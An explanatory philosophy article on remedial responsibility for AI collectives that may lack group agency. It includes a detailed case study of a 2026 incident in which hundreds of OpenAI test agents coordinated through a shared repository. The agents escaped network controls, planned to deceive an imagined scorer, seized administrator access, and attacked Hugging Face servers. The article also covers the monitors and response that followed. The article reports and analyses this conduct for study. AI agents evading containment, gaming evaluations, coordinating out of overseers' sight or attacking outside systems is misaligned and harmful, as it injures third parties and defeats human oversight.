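# Forward-looking remedial responsibility for AI collectives that lack clear agency

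## Blame for the past, duties for the future, and groups that may not be agents

Forward-looking remedial responsibility is the duty to fix a bad situation and keep it from recurring. It differs from blame, which applies to whoever did wrong in the past. Philosophers began to study the idea seriously in the 2000s, mainly for problems such as climate change and world poverty, where the harm is clear but the people who caused it are numerous, dispersed or dead. A similar problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal with little human direction. Companies run them in large numbers, often in contact with one another, and what they do together can differ from what any of them would do alone.

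An AI collective is a group of AI agents whose actions affect one another enough to produce results that none produces alone. Some of those results are harmful. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the example of agents that compete for a shared resource and exhaust it, though each behaves rationally by its own standards. It also mentions agents that combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Somebody then has to stop the collective, repair the damage and guard against a repeat. People usually decide who should do this by asking who did the harm. That method may fail for an AI collective because no single agent did the harm, the people who deployed the agents may not have foreseen it, and the collective itself may not be an agent.

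### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no settled way of dividing them up. The political theorist Alexa Zellentin offers a workable division in *Outcome Responsibility* (2018), and one of her everyday cases can illustrate all of it. A man lights a bonfire in his garden, and his neighbour's shed burns down.

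Suppose first that the neighbour had coated the shed, without telling anyone, in something so flammable that a normally harmless spark set it alight. The man is still causally responsible, meaning that he has a central place in the chain of events, because his fire started the blaze. But Zellentin thinks one might reasonably hold whoever made the shed dangerous responsible for the damage. Causal responsibility alone does little to settle who is morally responsible. A young child can be causally responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out, and so can a person who flips a switch with no reason to expect that it will cause an explosion.

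In another version of the case, the shed is an ordinary one. The man took all the usual precautions, but a freak gust caught a dry piece of wood. Few people would blame him, yet most would expect him to apologise and pay. Zellentin, building on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré and the political philosopher David Miller, calls this outcome responsibility, meaning that although the man did nothing wrong, the damage traces back to something he chose to do, closely enough to give the neighbour a claim on him. Part of the argument for it is that someone has to bear the loss, and it looks fairer for that to be the person who caused it than the victim.

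If the man saw embers drifting towards the shed and kept feeding the fire, he is also morally responsible, and it is appropriate to blame him. All these judgments are about backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable, and possibly blameworthy, for something that has happened.

Remedial responsibility is a special duty to put a bad situation right. If a man's fire spreads to his neighbour's shed, someone needs to put it out now and replace the shed later, however the fire started. The man may have both duties. But if he has burned his hands, the duty to use the hose passes to whoever is standing next to it, even if that person had no part in starting the fire.

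Outcome responsibility and remedial responsibility are easy to run together, and Zellentin complains that Honoré and Miller sometimes do so. In her own account, having brought about the damage is not enough to create a duty to repair it; the victim must also have suffered a wrongful loss. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, draws the connection more tightly. He imagines a polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. Lasting damage comes to light afterwards, and the polluter must clean it up or compensate for it, even though he could not have foreseen it. Miller allows exceptions, and one of them bears on AI: the duty may lapse where the causal connection between the waste and the damage is very indirect. In a large AI collective the connection between one developer's choices and the eventual harm will often be just that. A developer could therefore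 accept Miller's view of the river and still deny owing anything, unless some other link ties the developer to the harm. (Miller's wider theory supplies several such links.)

After a fire, someone may have to do more than repair the damage. Somebody should watch the embers overnight, and the village may want a rule about bonfires in high wind. Forward-looking responsibility covers these tasks too, because it means being charged with bringing about or maintaining a state of affairs from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) treats remedying harm and preventing a repeat as parts of one charge. It also distinguishes this charge from an obligation to perform a particular act, since a person responsible for a state of affairs must use judgment about how to achieve it. That latitude matters for AI collectives because an overseer can seldom list in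 advance the steps that will keep one safe. People who neglect a forward-looking duty may still deserve blame for the neglect.

### What blame requires

Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions for blame, but their lists usually overlap. For Zellentin, people are to blame only if they could and should have known of the possible harm, could have acted otherwise, and caused the harm. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's first condition is agency, which requires acting autonomously and intentionally and being able to tell right from wrong. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) applies their account to machines. Besides a causal link, blame therefore requires agency, control and knowledge. The man who went on feeding the fire had all three, but each becomes doubtful when many AI agents interact.

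People already dispute whether a single AI agent can tell right from wrong in the sense that blame requires. For a collective, one must first identify the agent in question. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, asks whether seventeen running copies of the model Claude make one agent or seventeen. The answer depends on whether one counts by model, by running copy or by the goals that several copies share. Developers can copy an agent at will. They can also replace its underlying model, instructions and working memory piece by piece, and it may still be the same agent at the end. Systems from different companies can also work together, so a group that behaves as a unit may span several companies.

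Control is just as hard to locate. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms on which an agent interacts with thousands of others, each deployed by different people, and absorbs strategies from them. If the agent then does harm, nobody may be able to trace its conduct to any one person's choices. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly concludes that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. It adds that agents do not reliably behave as if they answered to their owners.

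The individual agents may lack control too. An agent reacting to hundreds of others may have been unable to prevent the outcome. The philosopher Joseph Metz raises this difficulty about people who jointly fail to prevent a harm, since it is hard to see what someone contributes to the failure if she could have made no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on collective responsibility, he answers by looking at what the group could have done. Applying that answer to an AI collective again raises the question of what the group is.

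Knowledge can be scattered in the same way. Dastani and Yazdanpanah imagine a self-driving car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian hidden behind a building. The car's ignorance seems a weaker excuse if it could have asked another vehicle, the junction's coordination system or a camera on the building. In an AI collective, too, the facts that would reveal a danger may be spread across many agents, none of which has enough of them to foresee it. Someone could perhaps have pooled those facts, but saying who should have done so already assigns a responsibility.

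These doubts do not excuse everyone. A company that saw its agents behave dangerously in trials and released them anyway would have enough knowledge and control to deserve blame on any of these accounts. The difficulty arises when a harm cannot be traced to anyone with that much knowledge and control.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His first case contains no gap. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the cost. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns as it goes, storing pictures of the ground it has crossed with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and that it again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall.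 The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it correctly, but the vehicle's decision drew on experience it gathered after landing. In another case, an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. A responsibility gap is now commonly understood as a harm that seems to call for blame even though no one meets the conditions for being blamed. Matthias used the term more broadly, treating moral and legal responsibility together and including liability. Yet his own example of a sandstorm shows that remedy does not always require blame, since taxes and insurance can spread the cost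 of an accident that was nobody's fault. Whether remedy can do without blame in general is contested, and several philosophers deny that the gap is as wide as Matthias thought.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that writers on groups use "responsibility gap", or "void", in a different sense, for cases where a group is responsible for an outcome but no individual in it is. This can happen when, for example, a committee of three must appoint a lecturer who is good at both teaching and research. Ann thinks the candidate is good at both, Ben thinks she is good only at teaching, and Cara thinks she is good only at research. If they vote on each requirement separately, she passes both by two to one and is appointed, although Ben and Cara each believe she fails one. Logicians call this a discursive dilemma. Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure of this general kind can avoid both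 gaps and what they call the fragmentation of responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in which one member decides. The result applies to committees with a fixed procedure, which many AI collectives lack, so it does not carry over directly. But it does show that the way a group combines its members' judgments can create a gap even when no learning machine is involved.

The two usages matter here because an AI collective might produce either kind of gap. If the collective is an agent that can deserve blame, it may be guilty while its members are innocent, as might be true of the committee. If it is not an agent, there may be nobody to blame.

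### When a group is an agent

A group agent is a group that has aims and beliefs of its own, distinct from those of its members, and acts on them. The most widely used account comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and List restates it for machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets these conditions. List argues that a company that judges a market to be growing and moves to capture it meets them too.

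Economists and political scientists cannot make good sense of what firms and states do unless they treat them as pursuing goals. For List, this is why the company's beliefs and aims are more than a figure of speech: if we need a property to explain something, that is some reason to believe the property is real. The reason is provisional, because better theories may come along. By this test, the pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, since treating them as one explains nothing. List also excludes workers on strike, who cooperate and may share an intention, because each worker still acts as an individual. A group whose members quarrel can still be an agent, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

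Philosophers accept group agency less readily than individual human agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), which also uses List's conditions, calls group agency well established but less axiomatic. List observed that computer scientists working on multi-agent systems had mostly studied how the agents interact and had seldom asked whether the whole system becomes an agent. That has begun to change. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents could form group agents in List and Pettit's sense, such as fully automated corporations, either because someone designs them that way or because markets in AI services push them together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* addresses the worry that simpler systems might accidentally form a group agent with goals that no member has.

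A collective can also be borderline, meaning that it meets some of the usual tests for being a group agent and fails or only partly meets others. Agents that write to a common log share a picture of their situation, though the log may contradict itself and some agents may never read it. They may all pursue one aim because a developer gave them identical instructions, which leaves open whether the group has the aim or only each member does. They may divide up work and keep to the division but have no way of settling a dispute. The explanatory test can give uneven results too, since treating the collective as one agent may predict its behaviour well for an hour and badly after that. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a study of a message board through which AI agents passed assignments and commitments to one another, describes a similar case. It does not claim that the board met every criterion of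 corporate agency, but it holds that nobody can explain an agent's actions there from its original task alone.

Clearly passing a test for agency would not be enough to make a collective blameworthy. List argues that moral agency requires more than goals and the means to pursue them. He and Pettit say that a group deserves blame only if the matter is grave, the group has full knowledge of its guilt, and it gives what they call full consent of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on collective responsibility says that they argue too little for the last condition. List and Pettit reply that nobody has fully explained control in individuals either, so groups face no special difficulty. That is a fair reply to someone who already believes that groups can control what they do, but it gives a sceptic little reason to believe it, especially about a collective whose members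 met an hour ago.

### Author, bearer and object

The philosopher Kurt Bayertz, whose scheme Zellentin adopts, analysed responsibility as a relation with four places: someone who is responsible, someone entitled to hold them responsible, something they are responsible for, and a standard by which to judge. A collective can occupy more than one of these places, and much of the confusion about AI collectives comes from not specifying which they occupy.

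A collective may be the author of a harm, meaning the harm was its own doing and it might have to answer for it. It may be the bearer of a duty, meaning it has to act. Or it may be the object of a duty, meaning some bearer must repair, watch or restrain it.

Blame seems to require agency, since a mere cause, such as the gust of wind, isn't blameworthy. Bearing a duty seems to require agency too, though less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article holds that forward-looking collective responsibility requires purposeful agents but not a collective mind or shared intentions. The bearer must at least be able to act and take charge of seeing something done. The thing a duty concerns needs none of these abilities. The person who sits up with the embers has a duty concerning them, though the embers have no aims. A dog that has bitten a child is a more instructive example, because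 its owner must keep it on a lead whether or not it deserves blame. To do that well, the owner has to know what provokes the dog.

Most philosophers who write about forward-looking collective responsibility ask about groups as the bearers of that responsibility. In his lectures on climate change, Miller asks who should bear the duty to act, and he settles on nation-states because they can coordinate individuals' actions on the scale required. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Stephanie Collins starts from what she describes as a growing consensus among philosophers that states are corporate moral agents and can bear duties as entities distinct from their members. She then asks how those duties are distributed. Virginia Held asks whether bystanders at an assault who are strangers to one another share responsibility for failing to organise and stop it. All of them need to know what a group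 must be like for it to be fair to place a duty on it.

An AI collective raises that question too, but the more pressing one is what other parties owe with regard to it. These include the companies that train the agents, the customers who deploy them, the firms whose computers run them and the public bodies that regulate all of these. Law and ordinary morality already treat such parties as able to have duties. They may not yet have any means of acting together, which is a real obstacle, but it is a problem of human organisation and would remain even if everyone agreed on what the AI collective was.

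So there is a case for assigning the remedial work without first settling whether the collective is an agent. The dog on its lead is a reason for caution. Someone who has to restrain a collective may need to know whether it will work around an obstacle, or whether shutting down a few of its members will stop the rest, and these questions are hard to separate from questions about agency. It remains open whether oversight of an AI collective can proceed while its agency is unsettled.

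## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a borderline case

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to do this and had meant each agent to work alone. The agents organised the attack on a message board they had made, which preserved most of their messages to one another. This record makes it possible to check in some detail whether they had become a group agent or were just many agents doing the same thing.

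*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in late July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the board containing over 70,000 messages and files.

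### How the agents came together

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Nearly all of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, but with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

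Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym puts the share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI's technical report on the incident counts 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, but they all installed software from one shared repository. Agents that were stuck explored the repository and noticed traces of other agents. Late on 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the repository as a message board. During the same period, agents also got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

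Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days on ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. The attack grew out of that work, because they hoped that data held at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer operated.

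Early on 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Another reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined quickly, though some may have helped only briefly. By that afternoon about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face. Over three days the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

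### How far to trust the record

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions agreed with the investigators. It could remove any non-public information from what they published, but they state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

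The evidence for group agency may also be biased. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the outlook of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, so anyone who argues from this evidence that the collective was a group agent should allow for that bias.

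The record is nearly complete for the agents on the board. The investigators found a likely author among their transcripts for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests. But OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so they show little about the tens of thousands of agents that ran at the same time and never used it.

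### The case for a group agent

List's conditions for agency are, in short, beliefs, aims and the capacity to act on them. Here, a single agent's "beliefs" and "aims" are shorthand for what it wrote in its reasoning and how it then behaved. The question is whether the collective also had beliefs and aims.

The collective had something close to shared beliefs. A mistaken belief in a strict scorer spread through the board, and hundreds of agents acted on it for days. The agent that founded the board passed the belief on, with a file of its findings, to a successor that had a much larger budget for its run. Agents also revised their shared picture when evidence contradicted it. When their working environments began to restart without warning, one agent blamed a shortage of memory. That explanation lost support after others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and eventually an agent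 built an automatic log to show everyone when the restarts occurred. The board thus contained a better picture of the situation than any single agent had gathered.

The collective's apparent aim also differed from the one OpenAI had given its members, which was for each agent to complete its own task by the intended route. Before the attack, most of the effort on the board went into finding a way to cheat that would work for everyone. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help. The most active coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It had written in its reasoning, "We should obey collective," and it seems to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word.

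The collective also had a rough division of labour and some rules for acting on these beliefs and aims. The same coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their work to others, and 9 of the 30 runs that the investigators sampled had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, and they named owners for shared files and tools. In one small team, a file that everyone relied on disappeared while its owner was not answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

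The rules could also stop an agent from acting. One agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped it.

List's explanatory test also supports this reading. Someone who knew only the agents' individual tasks would have expected each to keep working on its own program, and would have had trouble explaining why hundreds of them turned to the same company on the same morning. Many agents that joined had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own task, but hoped to find something useful and share it. A simpler explanation is that the collective was trying to learn about the scorer and had found a promising place to look.

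### The case for an aggregate

The rival explanation is that the agents were very similar and had the same problem. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one model, and many had tasks that could not be done. When a supermarket opens another till, shoppers from several queues move to it at once because each wants to leave sooner and can see the opening, but nobody thinks they have formed a group agent. On this reading, the agents only used the board to learn about an opportunity, which each then took for its own reasons.

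The agents' stated reasons offer some support. Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
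| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons for joining, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications. Still, only a quarter of the agents appear to have joined because of an assignment or a division of labour, and about a fifth to help others. Nearly all sought information about the scorer, which an agent with an impossible task would seek for its own use. So the collective's aim might be just the sum of its members' aims.

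The sacrifices also look less striking on this reading. Many of the volunteers had already seen their flag by an illegitimate route and thought the imagined scorer would fail them regardless, so they believed they had little to lose. One agent proposed such an experiment and prepared to take part, but withdrew minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task seemed too high. Self-interest cannot explain why agents often shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, but training might. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings without it. If so, each agent was individually disposed to help others. Like List's strikers, the agents could have cooperated and shared an intention without forming a group agent.

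The collective also had trouble controlling its members. An agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD. Anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but only 19 had done so by the end of 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a complaint that other agents had ignored requests to pause and were blocking a queue.

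No one directed the whole attack either. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as others took charge, and it lost interest once Hugging Face's systems turned out to have no visible connection to the ExploitGym tasks. A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one, and OpenAI quotes two that refused after seeing what was happening on the board. A few refusals prove little, since firms and states have dissenters too. The ignored HOLDs are better evidence that the agents were an aggregate, because a group that cannot reliably get its members to follow its decisions has only a weak capacity to act as a single agent.

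### What would settle it

The collective fits the description of a borderline case. It comes closest to meeting the condition about beliefs, since the agents pooled and corrected what they knew. Its aim is harder to interpret because nearly everything it pursued would also have suited most of its members. It could act, but not reliably. The small team with the missing file is a stronger candidate for group agency than the whole board, because it had a settled rule, a precedent for making exceptions and a member willing to follow both. Several small group agents may have existed inside a larger collective that was not itself a group agent.

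It would be most useful to know how often agents obeyed to their own disadvantage, but the published accounts give only examples of compliance and defiance, not rates. If agents that still had a good chance of completing their own tasks regularly gave way to a HOLD or accepted a harmful assignment, it would be hard to treat the collective's aim as the sum of its members' private aims. The transcripts may already contain the answer. Wijk and colleagues ran automated searches for joint projects and team structures, but didn't have time to make much use of the results.

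To test the role of shared organisation, researchers could give the same model the same tasks and let the agents read one another's discoveries, but remove assignments, vetoes and requests. If about as many agents still attacked an outside company, the aggregate reading would explain the attack well enough. If far fewer did, that would suggest that the organisation contributed to the attack. Only OpenAI could run this experiment with the original model, which it has locked away. The investigators were never able to query it.

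It would also help to know whether the collective's aims outlasted its members. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running simultaneously. The investigators suspect, but do not know, that an outside process ended them. The attack then lost momentum, as one would expect if it had depended on particular agents, but the data had also turned out to be of little use for fooling the scorer. Later agents found the board again and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier ones to regain control of the repository. This does not show that a group had survived, since people often use tools left by strangers. Evidence that the later agents took over unfinished plans and commitments would be stronger, but the investigation did not cover that period.

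### Who noticed, stopped and repaired it

The warning signs began two months before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the shared repository asking others for a missing file, and more agents soon began leaving notes. By 26 May, some had used the repository to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using the notes at about that time, along with instances of forbidden internet access. It now concedes that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

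On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the repository as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the repository down. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the repository, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the repository software, and brought a rebuilt version online. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

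The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents built a new board the next day. OpenAI had repaired the software. But it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier boards, and the model kept whatever it had learned from them.

On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents still active in its systems. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a customer's workspace they had taken over, and it made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

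On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its response, and that its investigation had turned up an OpenAI address. The companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

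OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, and gave the company's staff special access to OpenAI models to help improve their defences. The research model took longer to contain. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, and it halted training and use of the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found.

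Outsiders wanted a fuller explanation. On 24 July, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report once its review was complete, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for several remedies. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* lists among them $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of details for others in the industry to study. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day as Wijk and colleagues' findings.

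### OpenAI's plan of action

The plan in that report covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. On security, OpenAI is restricting the network access of its research systems and placing high-risk work behind separate layers of isolation, so that one failure does not expose everything else. It is also building tools that use its models to search for weaknesses, and tools that let responders quickly halt every run of a given type.

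The monitoring relies on programs that read agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI had used such monitors elsewhere but not on the evaluations in this incident. It now requires them for training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is still working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but catching the same incident is an easy test, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues' agreement excluded the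 planned repairs, and they did not assess the claim.

OpenAI plans to reward models during training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It will also set thresholds for intervening when bad behaviour appears during a training run, and evaluate models that it uses only internally.

The changes to incident response address the failures of May and June most directly. Unauthorised coordination between agents will become a trigger for escalating a concern, whether or not anyone thinks the agents form a group agent. OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must respond, who may stop a run, who notifies affected parties and who may approve a restart. The plan is almost entirely about preventing another incident at OpenAI, and it does not mention the computing power that Delangue requested.

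## The view that responsibility needs an agent, and ways to make the collective answerable

OpenAI's plan gives its own staff the job of preventing another attack without settling whether the agents on the board had become a group agent. Many philosophers would want that settled first, because they hold that responsibility always belongs to some agent and so can't be assigned without knowing which agents there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on collective responsibility describes agency as a condition of responsibility "of all kinds". Philosophers who accept this condition disagree about whether a group can ever be the responsible agent. Other writers think a society can decide to make an AI system answerable, whatever the system turns out to be.

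### The individualist objection

Individualists hold that only individual people can bear moral responsibility. H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948. He held that people are guilty only of conduct they themselves thought wrong, so blaming a group means blaming some of its members for what others did. R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that the idea makes no sense, because a moral fault comes from a faulty moral choice and groups make no moral choices. In his view, calling a group guilty is a mistake about what kind of thing a group is. Jan Narveson (2002) holds that only an individual can literally bear full responsibility, which still allows people to call groups guilty as a figure of speech.

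The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article traces these objections to the assumptions that every action begins with an intention and that blame requires a bad intention or at least a moral fault. J. Angelo Corlett (2001) builds the first assumption into his definition of action, under which a group acts only when its own beliefs and desires cause what it does. Anything else it brings about is mere collective behaviour. By that definition, the collective attacked Hugging Face only if it had beliefs and aims of its own, which the record leaves unclear. If it had none, the only possible culprits are particular agents and people.

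Lewis's worry about fairness also applies to AI, but mainly to the companies behind the agents, since few people would mind if a program bore the blame for what other programs did. If a collective includes agents from twenty companies, a penalty on the collective will probably fall on all twenty, including those whose agents did nothing harmful.

Regulators therefore have a practical reason to decide whether a collective is an agent before they assign responsibility. If a regulator treats a mere crowd of agents as a group agent, it will give orders to something that cannot obey them, and the companies will be able to excuse themselves by blaming the collective. If it treats a real group agent as a crowd, it will add up the faults of the people involved and may find that they come to much less than the harm.

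### The ferry and the stampede

List and Pettit are most concerned about that shortfall. They agree that only agents can be responsible, but they count some groups as agents. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) uses Pettit's example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety at every level. But the law focused on individual liability, and nobody's responsibility seemed to match the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, as well as any employees at fault.

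He accepts that a shortfall does not prove a group responsible. For example, the paths of pedestrians in a town centre might converge in a way that nobody could foresee, causing a stampede that injures several people. No one behaved badly, and the pedestrians are too loose a collection to bear blame together, so there may be no responsibility to assign.

List distinguishes the ferry company from the pedestrians by the usual conditions of knowledge and control, and by the ability to judge what is right and act on it. He thinks a company with an ethics committee and a compliance department can meet these conditions. Outsiders can argue with it about its conduct, much as they would with a person. He therefore rejects Downie's claim that groups make no moral choices.

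The July collective falls between the company and the crowd. Its agents sometimes objected to one another's plans on moral grounds, but the veto on emailing a dataset's owner applied to only one email, and the few agents that refused to join the attack did not stop the others.

### How a group's verdict can depart from its members' verdicts

An individualist can reply that a group's choices are only the sum of its members' choices. List and Pettit answer with the discursive dilemma, the puzzle that the committee appointing a lecturer faced. AI agents could face it too. Suppose three agents look after a company's database. They must delete the old copy if the new copy is complete and nobody still uses the old one, and otherwise keep it.

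| | Is the new copy complete? | Is the old copy out of use? | Delete the old copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conclusion, in which case it keeps the old copy without majority support for any reason to keep it. Alternatively, it can vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, in which case it deletes the old copy although two of the three agents think it should not. Under this second procedure, the agents' opinions still determine what the group does, but their opinions about deletion alone are not enough to predict the result. One also has to know what they thought about each premise and how the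 group combines their votes.

Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, describe a more extreme case. A company goes into administration, and the administrator makes the production committee vote only on the premises of its decisions. The committee approves fewer hours for safety engineers, delayed maintenance and higher output. Any two of these would be safe enough, but all three endanger the workers. Each member votes for only two measures, but all three win a majority, and several workers die in an accident. The committee has decided to compromise safety, although no member supports doing so.

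For every member to reject the conclusion, there must be at least three premises. With only two, each member who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise, so a committee of *n* members casts at least *n* votes against the premises. But if both premises win a majority, each receives fewer than *n*/2 votes against, or fewer than *n* in total. With three premises, each can win a majority even though every member rejects one of them.

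The dilemma shows that a group can reach a verdict that most or all of its members would reject, which explains how every member might be innocent. It does not show that the group has aims, or that it could notice a danger and change course, since a spreadsheet that tallied the three agents' votes on the premises would also return "delete".

AI groups don't usually vote on premises either. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most systems in which language models solve problems together rely on majority voting, consensus or a judge. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes four voting methods, in which each agent picks one answer, ranks the answers, divides up to 25 points among them, or lists all those it approves. In all four, the agents vote on finished answers. A judge could more easily produce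 a verdict that no member proposed, because it is a new agent that reads the others' reasoning and writes its own answer.

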